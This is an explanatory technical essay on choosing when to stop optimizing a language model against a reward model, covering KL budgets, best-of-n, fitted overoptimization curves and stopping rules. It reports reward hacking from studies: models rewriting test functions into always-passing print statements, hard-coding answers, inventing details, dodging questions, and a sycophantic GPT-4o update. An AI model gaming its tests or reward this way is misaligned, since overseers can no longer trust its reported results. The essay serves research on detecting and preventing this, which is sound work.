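# When to stop optimizing an AI system against a reward model: fixed budgets certified in advance versus stopping on uncertainty signals during training

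## Why training against a reward model needs a stopping point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model toward qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or the faithfulness of a summary. Developers collect human judgments of the model's answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, so if training against it goes on long enough, the answers usually stop improving and may get worse while their scores keep rising. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop.

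### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked through the whole procedure on a small task, shortening posts from the website Reddit to fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They started from a language model that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Paid labelers then looked at pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one, and the team released 64,832 such comparisons. From these the team trained a reward model, which takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number r(x, y). Its training minimizes, on average over the comparisons,

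loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 amounts to predicting a coin flip, and a gap of 1 to predicting that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring summary 73% of the time.

The last step is to optimize the language model's responses against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model in training, called the policy, generates a response, and the reward model scores it. PPO then changes the policy's weights slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. A run consists of thousands of these updates. Best-of-n is a simpler method that doesn't change the weights. The policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest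 score. More PPO steps or a larger n mean more optimization against the same reward model.

### Proxy reward rises, gold reward turns

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward. Experiments use a better measurement, the gold reward, to stand in for true quality. It can come from human judgment, an exact checker, or a much larger reward model. The proxy and gold rewards can agree well on ordinary pairs of outputs. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labelers' choices on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers matched each other. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

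Optimization can turn a minor flaw in a reward model into a large one, as an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model has three possible outputs. Two are common (probability 0.49 each) and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6; the third is rare (probability 0.02) and has quality 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the rare output scores so high that it gets the highest proxy reward of the three. Proxy reward and quality still correlate positively across the model's normal outputs, so anyone testing the reward model on those outputs would find it informative. Optimization multiplies each output's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. Because of the positive correlation, a little optimization shifts probability toward the better outputs and raises average quality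 above its starting value of 0.74. Much more optimization moves nearly all the probability to the rare output, and average quality falls toward 0.4.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, each with more optimization than the last, and asked human labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference. One heavily optimized policy summarized a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and it summarized unrelated posts in a similar style.

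Human labels were too expensive for tracing the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took the people out. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold standard and labeled the comparisons, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies. Gold reward rose and then fell under both PPO and best-of-n, and the team fitted curves to it. The amount of optimization at which gold reward is highest is the gold peak, and training past it is overoptimization. (A gold reward model is still a model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.)

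Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in the course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that an overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts. Holding out more prompts will not reveal the problem, because a higher score no longer means the policy is better at the actual goal.

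The problem also affects newer models and methods other than PPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation in direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gold reward does not always fall, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three model families and found that gold reward leveled off without dropping, while 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not reflect gold quality. These policies still learned undesirable behavior. Depending on the proxy, they invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions or dodged factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. A flat average gold score may therefore already be a reason to stop.

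### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Training steps are a poor unit for the amount of optimization, since one step can be large or small depending on the settings. Researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples many responses from the trained policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability before training, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats, and it is 0 for an unchanged policy. At 1 nat a typical response has become about 2.7 times as probable as before, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times.

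The same ratio appears inside PPO training. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the bare score r(x, y) but

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

so that each nat of movement costs β units of reward. They gave two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned. One might hope that a penalty makes a stopping point unnecessary. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues it did not: gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, and a larger β just made the run settle earlier. Choosing β was then another way of choosing where to stop. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

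For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy can be calculated from the ranks of the responses. Suppose we rank every response the policy could give by proxy reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random response has a rank u distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the best of n draws has a rank with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of a response at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-n draws. Because log u averages −1/n over those draws, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

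| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

In best-of-n sampling, each additional nat of KL divergence requires nearly three times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at n = 12,500 because generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs.

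The calculation assumes that the n draws are practically never identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. If no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraph-long answers, δ is usually tiny and the formula is nearly exact. For yes-or-no questions, the formula can be far too high, and a developer who relied on it would greatly overestimate how far the policy had moved.

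A more practical mistake is to apply a KL value from one method to another. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the gold peak and to pass it. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, PPO runs went as far as 150 nats, compared with 8.4 for the largest n in best-of-n, though the two figures were computed somewhat differently. A limit of 6 nats measured with best-of-n is therefore almost useless for deciding where a PPO run should end.

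### Deciding without gold reward

If developers could measure gold reward at every step, they could train until it peaks and keep that version, but measuring it is expensive. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of labeler hours for their training data alone. Human judgments are also noisy (their researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons), so detecting a small change takes many labels. Estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 2,500 comparisons, and a run can have dozens of versions to test.

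Testing only the finished model takes less work than testing throughout training, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends doing so with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests. A final test can catch a bad model, but it can't show when during training the problem began, and it can miss the problem entirely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that did well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company blamed the mix of reward signals, not the length of training, so the case is better evidence that measurements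 were missing than that training should have stopped earlier.

The stopping point must then come from measurements made before the run, or from something cheap enough to compute throughout it.

A fixed budget is a limit on training steps, KL divergence or n that the developer sets and justifies before the run starts. The developer may base the limit on an earlier experiment in which gold reward was available, or on a forecast. For example, *SimHack* (2026) uses reference runs to predict the step at which reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) becomes common in training recipes that nobody has run yet, with a median error of 11.3%. In both cases, the limit is reliable only to the extent that the earlier runs resemble the new one.

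A runtime signal is a quantity computed during training that is meant to show that the proxy reward has stopped being reliable. The best-known example is disagreement among several reward models that score the same response. A developer can use a signal in three ways. Stopping ends the run once the signal crosses a threshold. A penalty subtracts some multiple of the signal from the reward, so training continues and the policy can still produce a doubtful response if its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty. A constraint also lets training continue but sets a limit that no amount of extra reward is supposed to override. A signal used for stopping has to change at about the right time in the run, while one used as a penalty has to identify the right individual responses, because it changes what the policy learns from each of them.

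### False stops and missed stops

Every stopping rule can fail in two ways. It can halt a run that is still improving (a false stop) or let a run continue after it has begun to get worse (a missed stop).

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several stopping rules on errors of this kind, using a simulated computing platform that trains many models at once. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept improving to the end.

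| Rule | Declining runs halted | Healthy runs halted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt every RLHF run at 50% or 65% of its length | 100% | 64.5% |
| Halt when training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Halt after two successive drops in an evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The fixed rule's heavy loss is only weak evidence against fixed budgets, because the rule applied one arbitrary cutoff to every run, not based on any earlier measurement. The winning rule tracked a direct evaluation of quality, which is close to the gold reward that developers lack, and the simulator was built to include exactly the kind of decline that this rule is designed to detect. The scoring did favor the fixed rule in one respect, since it counted stopping a run at 50% as a success even though that run would have kept improving until at least 55%.

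The simulation is more useful for showing the trade-off between false stops and missed ones. When Zhang and colleagues required four successive drops before halting, the rule almost never fired, so it avoided false stops but missed nearly all the necessary ones. Stopping early saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations came after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% when they came after every 30%, because the warning arrived so late.

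How to balance the errors depends on how much harm each one does. A false stop gives up quality that further training would have added. A missed stop wastes computation and may put a worse model into use. The developer can partly reverse a missed stop by returning to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), but identifying the best checkpoint takes at least a few gold measurements.

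## Setting a fixed budget from gold measurements

To find out how far a policy can be optimized before it gets worse, a developer can deliberately optimize one against the proxy well past the point where trouble is likely. This requires a setting where gold reward is practical to measure. The developer then finds where gold reward was highest and sets the budget for later runs somewhat below that point.

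### Overoptimizing on purpose

The trial run should use the same reward model as the planned run, or one trained in the same way on a similar amount of data. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints and has each one answer the same set of prompts, none of which appear in training. From the answers, the developer estimates each checkpoint's KL divergence and computes its average gold reward. The run has to continue until gold reward has clearly fallen, because until then the position of the peak is a guess. If the gold measure shares some of the proxy's errors, the measured peak will come too late.

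Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL behaves like a squared distance. In their PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checkpoints saved at equal step intervals are about evenly spaced in d, which helps when fitting a curve.

Best-of-n needs no training run at all. The developer generates a pool of N responses to each prompt, scores them with both the proxy and the gold measure, and ranks them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. In a random draw of n responses from the pool, the one at rank j wins with probability

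C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for every n up to N, all from a single pool.

The gold score has to be averaged over many prompts, because its smooth rise and fall appears only in the average. For example, Gao and colleagues print the answers the proxy picked from n samples for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picked "A sponge", at n = 100 a muddled sentence about tornadoes with a much lower gold score, and at n = 30,000 a pothole, which scored higher than the sponge.

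### Fitting a curve and finding its peak

The best-known curves come from the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a gold reward model in place of human labelers. In every pair of answers they marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, they trained the proxies on 90,000 and held out the rest. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, which makes R(d) the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. Two formulas described the gain well:

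best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

A larger a means that gold reward rises faster with d, and a larger b means that overoptimization reduces the gain sooner. Both values depend on the reward model and the method, so a and b from best-of-n cannot be used in the RL formula.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones on the data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which suggests it is more than a convenient fit. The RL formula has weaker support because they had no unseen data to test it on. It also can't be right near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this problem but made the predictions at larger distances substantially worse.

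To fit a and b, the developer can divide R by d, which leaves a − b d for best-of-n and a − b log d for RL. A plot of R/d against d for best-of-n, or against log d for RL, should then be a straight line with intercept a and slope −b. If the points follow a curve instead, the formula doesn't fit the data, and the developer shouldn't use it to locate the peak.

The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so

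d = a/(2b), KL = a²/(4b²), gain = a²/(4b)

(A caption in the paper of Gao and colleagues gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but that is where the peak lies, not how high it is.) For RL the slope is a − b log d − b, so log d = a/b − 1 and

d = exp(a/b − 1), KL = exp(2a/b − 2), gain = b exp(a/b − 1)

The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In RL, one value of a fit all proxy sizes, while b fell as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization. A developer who has measured a few small reward models could therefore forecast the peak for a larger one. Policy size mattered less, and with the same reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. This doesn't hold everywhere. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which studied a different training objective, reports severe overoptimization in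 a 2.8-billion-parameter model at KL values that both a smaller and a larger model tolerated.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose an RL trial gives a = 3 and b = 1. The gain peaks at d = exp(2) = 7.4, or about 55 nats, where it is also 7.4. If the developer overestimates a/b by 10%, as 3.3, the estimated peak moves to d = exp(2.3) = 10.0, or about 99 nats. That is nearly twice the right budget, but the true gain there is 10.0 × (3 − 2.3) = 7.0, only about 6% below the maximum. Underestimating a/b by 10% gives a budget of 30 nats and a gain about 4% below the maximum.

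The loss is small because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. If x is the budget's d divided by the d of the true peak, the share of the maximum gain that remains is x(1 − log x) for RL and x(2 − x) for best-of-n. In terms of KL this gives:

| Budget, relative to the KL at the true peak | Share of maximum gain, RL | Share of maximum gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% | 75% |
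| half | 95% | 91% |
| equal | 100% | 100% |
| double | 92% | 83% |
| four times | 61% | 0% |

Overshooting the peak by some factor loses more of the gain than stopping short by the same factor, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the error. This is a good reason to set the budget below the estimated peak. An RL budget of half the KL at the estimated peak gives up about 5% of the gain if the estimate is right, and reaches the true peak exactly if the estimate was double the true value.

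The error does limited damage in the RL example partly because a/b is only 3. The KL budget depends exponentially on a/b, so the same percentage error does more damage when the ratio is larger. At a/b = 5, a 10% overestimate multiplies the budget by 2.7 and loses 18% of the gain. With best-of-n, a 10% error in a/b always loses 1% of the gain, even though it can change n a great deal. If the true peak is at 4 nats, or n of about 150, a 10% overestimate sets the budget at about 340 samples.

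All of this assumes that gold reward changes smoothly around its peak. When a policy discovers an exploit that earns full reward without doing the task, gold reward can drop sharply without levelling off first. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and let them edit the function that ran the tests. The reward came from running code, not from a learned reward model. In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new ones. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and this kind of hacking dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared in both models and with all five random seeds.

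A budget of 20 steps would have ended those runs while the models were still trying to write correct programs, and a budget of 30 would have let the exploit take hold. A developer could not have predicted the change from the curve before step 25, because the two formulas describe a gradual loss and the policy had not yet found the exploit that worked. Reinforcement learning can also amplify an exploit quickly from a very low starting rate, and its onset differs between runs of the same recipe, as *SimHack* reports. For this kind of failure, developers should set the budget some margin below the earliest onset across several trial runs, not at the peak of a fitted curve.

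### When the measurements show no peak

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why, for best-of-n, it is unsafe to extend the gold reward curve and set a budget beyond the tested range, even when gold reward is still rising at the end of the trial.

Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses whose rank by proxy reward is u, on the same 0-to-1 scale used for the best-of-n KL formula. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) with weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, the weight moves toward the top, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of responses hardly shows until n approaches 1,000, however carefully the developer measures gold reward at smaller n. Gui and colleagues therefore advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the tested pool. Gao and colleagues did extrapolate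 successfully from n = 1,000 to 60,000, but with one gold model and one family of proxies. Their success can't rule out a flaw further up the ranking of another reward model.

Whether gold reward peaks depends on how the proxy's largest errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals a bounded gold reward plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, very large errors are so rare that the highest scores still go to the best responses, and gold reward keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which have a fatter tail, gold reward levels off. With still heavier tails, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and doesn't indicate quality, so gold reward eventually returns to its starting average. If the errors are largest on bad responses, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random.

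These results also affect how to search for the best n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a one-time calibration that uses gold scores to find the n where the slope of expected gold reward is zero. The calibration doesn't assume a formula for the curve. They tested it on a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with 12,600 responses per prompt. The method relies on their theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. That claim is too strong, and Gui and colleagues prove a weaker one, that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than Q(u).

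In a small example, gold reward is 0 for the lowest tenth of the proxy ranking, 2 from the 10th to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 2 above that. Expected gold reward rises from 1.70 at n = 1 to 1.79 at n = 2, falls to 1.05 at n = 50, and rises again to 1.63 at n = 1,000. A developer should therefore compute the whole curve over the tested range before choosing a budget, which requires nothing extra once the pool exists.

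With real reward models, many trials may find no peak within the tested range. Gui and colleagues combined 13 learned reward models with five tasks that have checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. They chose a cap on n from one half of the data and measured its benefit on the other half, because the highest of several noisy points tends to look better than it is. The eighth of responses ranked highest by the reward model was correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming benchmark. On that benchmark, one reward model did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. For three others, any selection by the reward model did worse than taking a random answer. The caps raised correctness by about 9 points compared with n = 32 in the six bad cases, but by less than 1 point on average over all 65. For the remaining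 combinations, the measurements justify using up to 32 samples but no more.

### How the budget grows with comparison data

A trial run measures the peak for a reward model trained on a particular amount of data. If the developer later collects ten times as many comparisons, the old budget is probably too low. Gao and colleagues found that more data improved gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. They couldn't find a simple rule for how a and b change with the amount of data.

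Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their model has a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses usable. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and allows the policy to move at most K nats from the starting policy, which knows nothing about the rewards. The gain in gold reward then satisfies

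gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit is whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the relevant data, and each part has a short proof.

The part with K follows from how much a policy can change an average by moving a given distance. For any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Take f to be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive number t. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

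gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every t, and the tightest choice, t = √(2K)/σ, gives σ√(2K). So the square root of KL, which Gao and colleagues used as their measure of distance, appears here as a ceiling on the gain.

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average no more than 2pM of them are usable for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is the mean. At best, the policy can choose the best of about 2pM responses, and the highest of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This limit is 3.7 standard deviations with 1,000 relevant responses and 5.3 with a million.

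Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling isn't far too high by describing a method that nearly reaches it. The developer takes √(2M) responses and compares every pair to get their complete ranking. The policy then picks the best usable response within its KL budget. For large budgets, the gain approaches the same formula with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. The gain grows at the same rate when labelers make random mistakes, provided mistakes become less likely as the gap in quality grows.

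Aouad and colleagues recommend, as a practical rule, that K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one can't increase the guaranteed improvement. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, but it drops out of the difference between the budgets for two dataset sizes. With ten times as many comparisons, the rule allows at most log 10 = 2.3 more nats, or half that if the lower bound describes the situation better. The rule can therefore only adjust a budget that a trial run has already established.

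The theorem also doesn't imply that gold reward will fall once optimization exceeds the budget. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing harder against such a proxy can't lower the average gold reward. The decline comes from the ways a trained reward model differs from that expected value.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each, and they varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n. They also tried exponential reweighting, which approximates the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty by giving more weight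 to high-scoring responses in a fixed pool.

The peak's height closely followed √(log M). The table shows how much of the variation (R²) each formula explained for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-n and error-free labels.

| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish poorly between log M and √(log M), because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range, where √(log M) is nearly linear in log M. When about a third of the labels were wrong, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. With error-free labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. Returns are slow under either form, since √(log M) rises by only 40% while the number of comparisons grows 500-fold.

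The fits test the peak's height, but a budget depends on its location. The best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues links the two, since the height a²/(4b) equals a/2 times the peak's d. If a stayed constant as the data grew, a height that rises with √(log M) would put the peak at a KL that grows roughly with log M, as the rule requires. Gao and colleagues didn't find such a regular pattern in a, so the rule for K remains a prediction of the theory.

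The assumptions further limit where the result applies. Real gold rewards aren't normally distributed. On four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distributions all leaned toward low scores. Every dataset in the experiment had the same number of comparisons per prompt, so the results don't cover collecting more judgments on prompts already in use. The experiment also didn't involve training a policy, so these results don't justify adding 2.3 nats to a PPO budget of 55 when the data grow tenfold.

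The theory also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs before knowing anything about the rewards. In practice a developer may collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a and b stay the same for each new reward model and the distances d add up, then k reward models used one after another allow k times the distance. In the example with a = 3 and b = 1, two reward models would move the peak from 55 to 218 nats and double the gain. They didn't test this, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough.

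## Checking that the budget fits the planned run

A budget from a trial run applies to another run only if the two are alike in everything that affects when gold reward peaks. To certify a budget, a developer therefore has to record the starting policy, the reward model, the optimization method and its settings, and the training prompts with their order. Researchers have varied several of these, and some matter much more than others. Chance matters too, since two runs with the same setup can go wrong at quite different steps.

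### Changing the optimization method

Gao and colleagues got consistent results with KL divergence when they kept to one optimization method, but they advise against using it to compare methods. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows only with log n. Each PPO update starts from the policy the previous update produced, so the changes accumulate.

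Some of that movement may have no effect on the reward. Suppose the starting policy opens its answers in 20 equally likely and equally good ways, and training makes it always use the same one. The policy has moved log 20 = 3.0 nats, and neither proxy nor gold reward has changed. A tiny movement, on the other hand, can do a lot of damage. If a policy gives harmful answers 1% of the time and training raises this to 10% without changing anything else, the KL divergence is only

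0.10 log(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 log(0.90/0.99) = 0.14 nats

A limit in nats is useful when the method stays the same, because the mix of harmless and harmful movement is then likely to stay similar.

Gao and colleagues also compared the methods by proxy reward, and on that scale PPO and best-of-n looked more alike. PPO at first needed more proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. However, a budget set in proxy reward applies to only one reward model. Training determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so two reward models can give very different scores to equally good answers.

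Some methods train no separate reward model, and one might expect them to need no budget. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of them: direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC. All three treat

β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

as the reward of a response and adjust the policy so that the preferred response in each comparison scores higher than the other. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Under all three methods, the share of comparisons that the model won rose and then fell as KL grew. Most runs with a loose KL constraint did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a budget of one full pass would have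 been far too long.

The RL formula from the previous section fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the RL formula, so we can't tell from these data which of the two is right.

Overoptimization is possible here because the comparisons cover only a tiny part of what a model can write. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which response A beats response B in one comparison, B beats A in another, and response C appears in neither. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% and gives C 99%, so the loss doesn't keep probability from moving to C. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on comparisons predicted summary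 quality. A developer who switches to one of these methods therefore needs new gold measurements.

### Changing the penalty, the learning rate or the policy

A KL penalty affects where a run ends. As the policy moves away from its starting point, each additional nat of KL tends to add less proxy reward, and the run settles roughly where that gain has fallen to the penalty coefficient β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had no other effect on gold reward, so it worked like early stopping. If this holds generally, a developer can change β and keep the same budget if it is set in nats. A budget set in proxy reward would become invalid, because penalized runs earned more proxy reward at the same KL with no measurable gain in gold reward.

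According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), however, a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though the run may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with only one policy size and one reward model size. They also found that PPO's built-in restraint on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why. It is therefore safest to treat the penalty coefficient, β, as part of the training recipe.

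Replacing the KL penalty is riskier. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for giving improbable responses. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the bonus can reward further drift. A model with 2.8 billion parameters trained stably with the KL penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but overoptimized with the bonus even at a rate 20 times lower. The learning rate also mattered, since models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters were stable with the bonus at 10⁻⁷ but overoptimized at 10⁻⁶. Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst, but it is less likely to explain why that model failed with all six sizes of bonus.

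The evidence on policy size appears to conflict. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak KL for both policy sizes. The larger policy moved fewer nats in the same number of steps, so a step budget set on the smaller policy would have stopped it before its peak. Rafailov and colleagues found that size had a large effect. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was the least affected.

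Both results may be right. Gao and colleagues changed the size of the policy but kept the same reward model. In DPO, the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and larger reward models tend to withstand more optimization. A budget in nats may therefore still hold for a different policy size if the reward model is separate and unchanged, but two sizes are weak evidence for such a rule.

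### When hacking takes over under different recipes

A planned run may differ from the trials in several ways at once, and testing every combination takes a lot of compute. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva developed *SimHack*, which uses a few low-compute reference runs to forecast when reward hacking will begin under new training recipes. They collected 325 training runs under 33 recipes, which took about 9,000 GPU hours.

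The runs trained two language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check that the team had left exploitable. In 305 of the runs, the weaker check was a test function that the model could write itself. In the other 20, it was a few examples in the prompt, whose answers the model could hard-code. An automatic detector labeled every response as correct, a hack or neither. In the 305 runs, a working program still counted as a hack if the model had added tests that, for instance, accepted a placeholder returning 0. The onset is the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

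Counting how often the starting policy hacks before training would be a shortcut, but in the experiments of Deng and colleagues this rate wasn't enough to predict onset. Some policies that hacked more at the start took substantially longer to reach onset, and some that hardly hacked at all discovered the exploit and amplified it quickly. *SimHack* cites Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) for the view that the rate is still informative about onset.

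The same starting policy also reached onset at very different steps when the team changed the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of responses per prompt. More responses led to earlier onset, probably because training can only reinforce a hack that has occurred, and more responses make one more likely to occur. If a policy hacks a given prompt 0.5% of the time, the probability of at least one hack is 8% with 16 responses and 27% with 64.

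### How the simulator works

For each training prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or neither, without using the model's weights. In the main experiments, the starting values come from 1,024 responses per prompt, sampled before training.

A simulated step begins with the prompts that the recipe schedules for it. For each one, the simulator draws the prescribed number of responses at random from the prompt's current probabilities. It then calculates how strongly training would reinforce each response. The real runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt, so the simulator uses the same comparison:

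strength = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation

Training reinforces a hack more strongly when it is rare. If one response out of 16 is a hack that scores 3.5 points and the others score 0.5, the hack has a strength of 3.9. Once half of the responses are hacks, each has a strength of only 1. Correct solutions score as high as hacks, so hacks become common more slowly on problems that the model can already solve.

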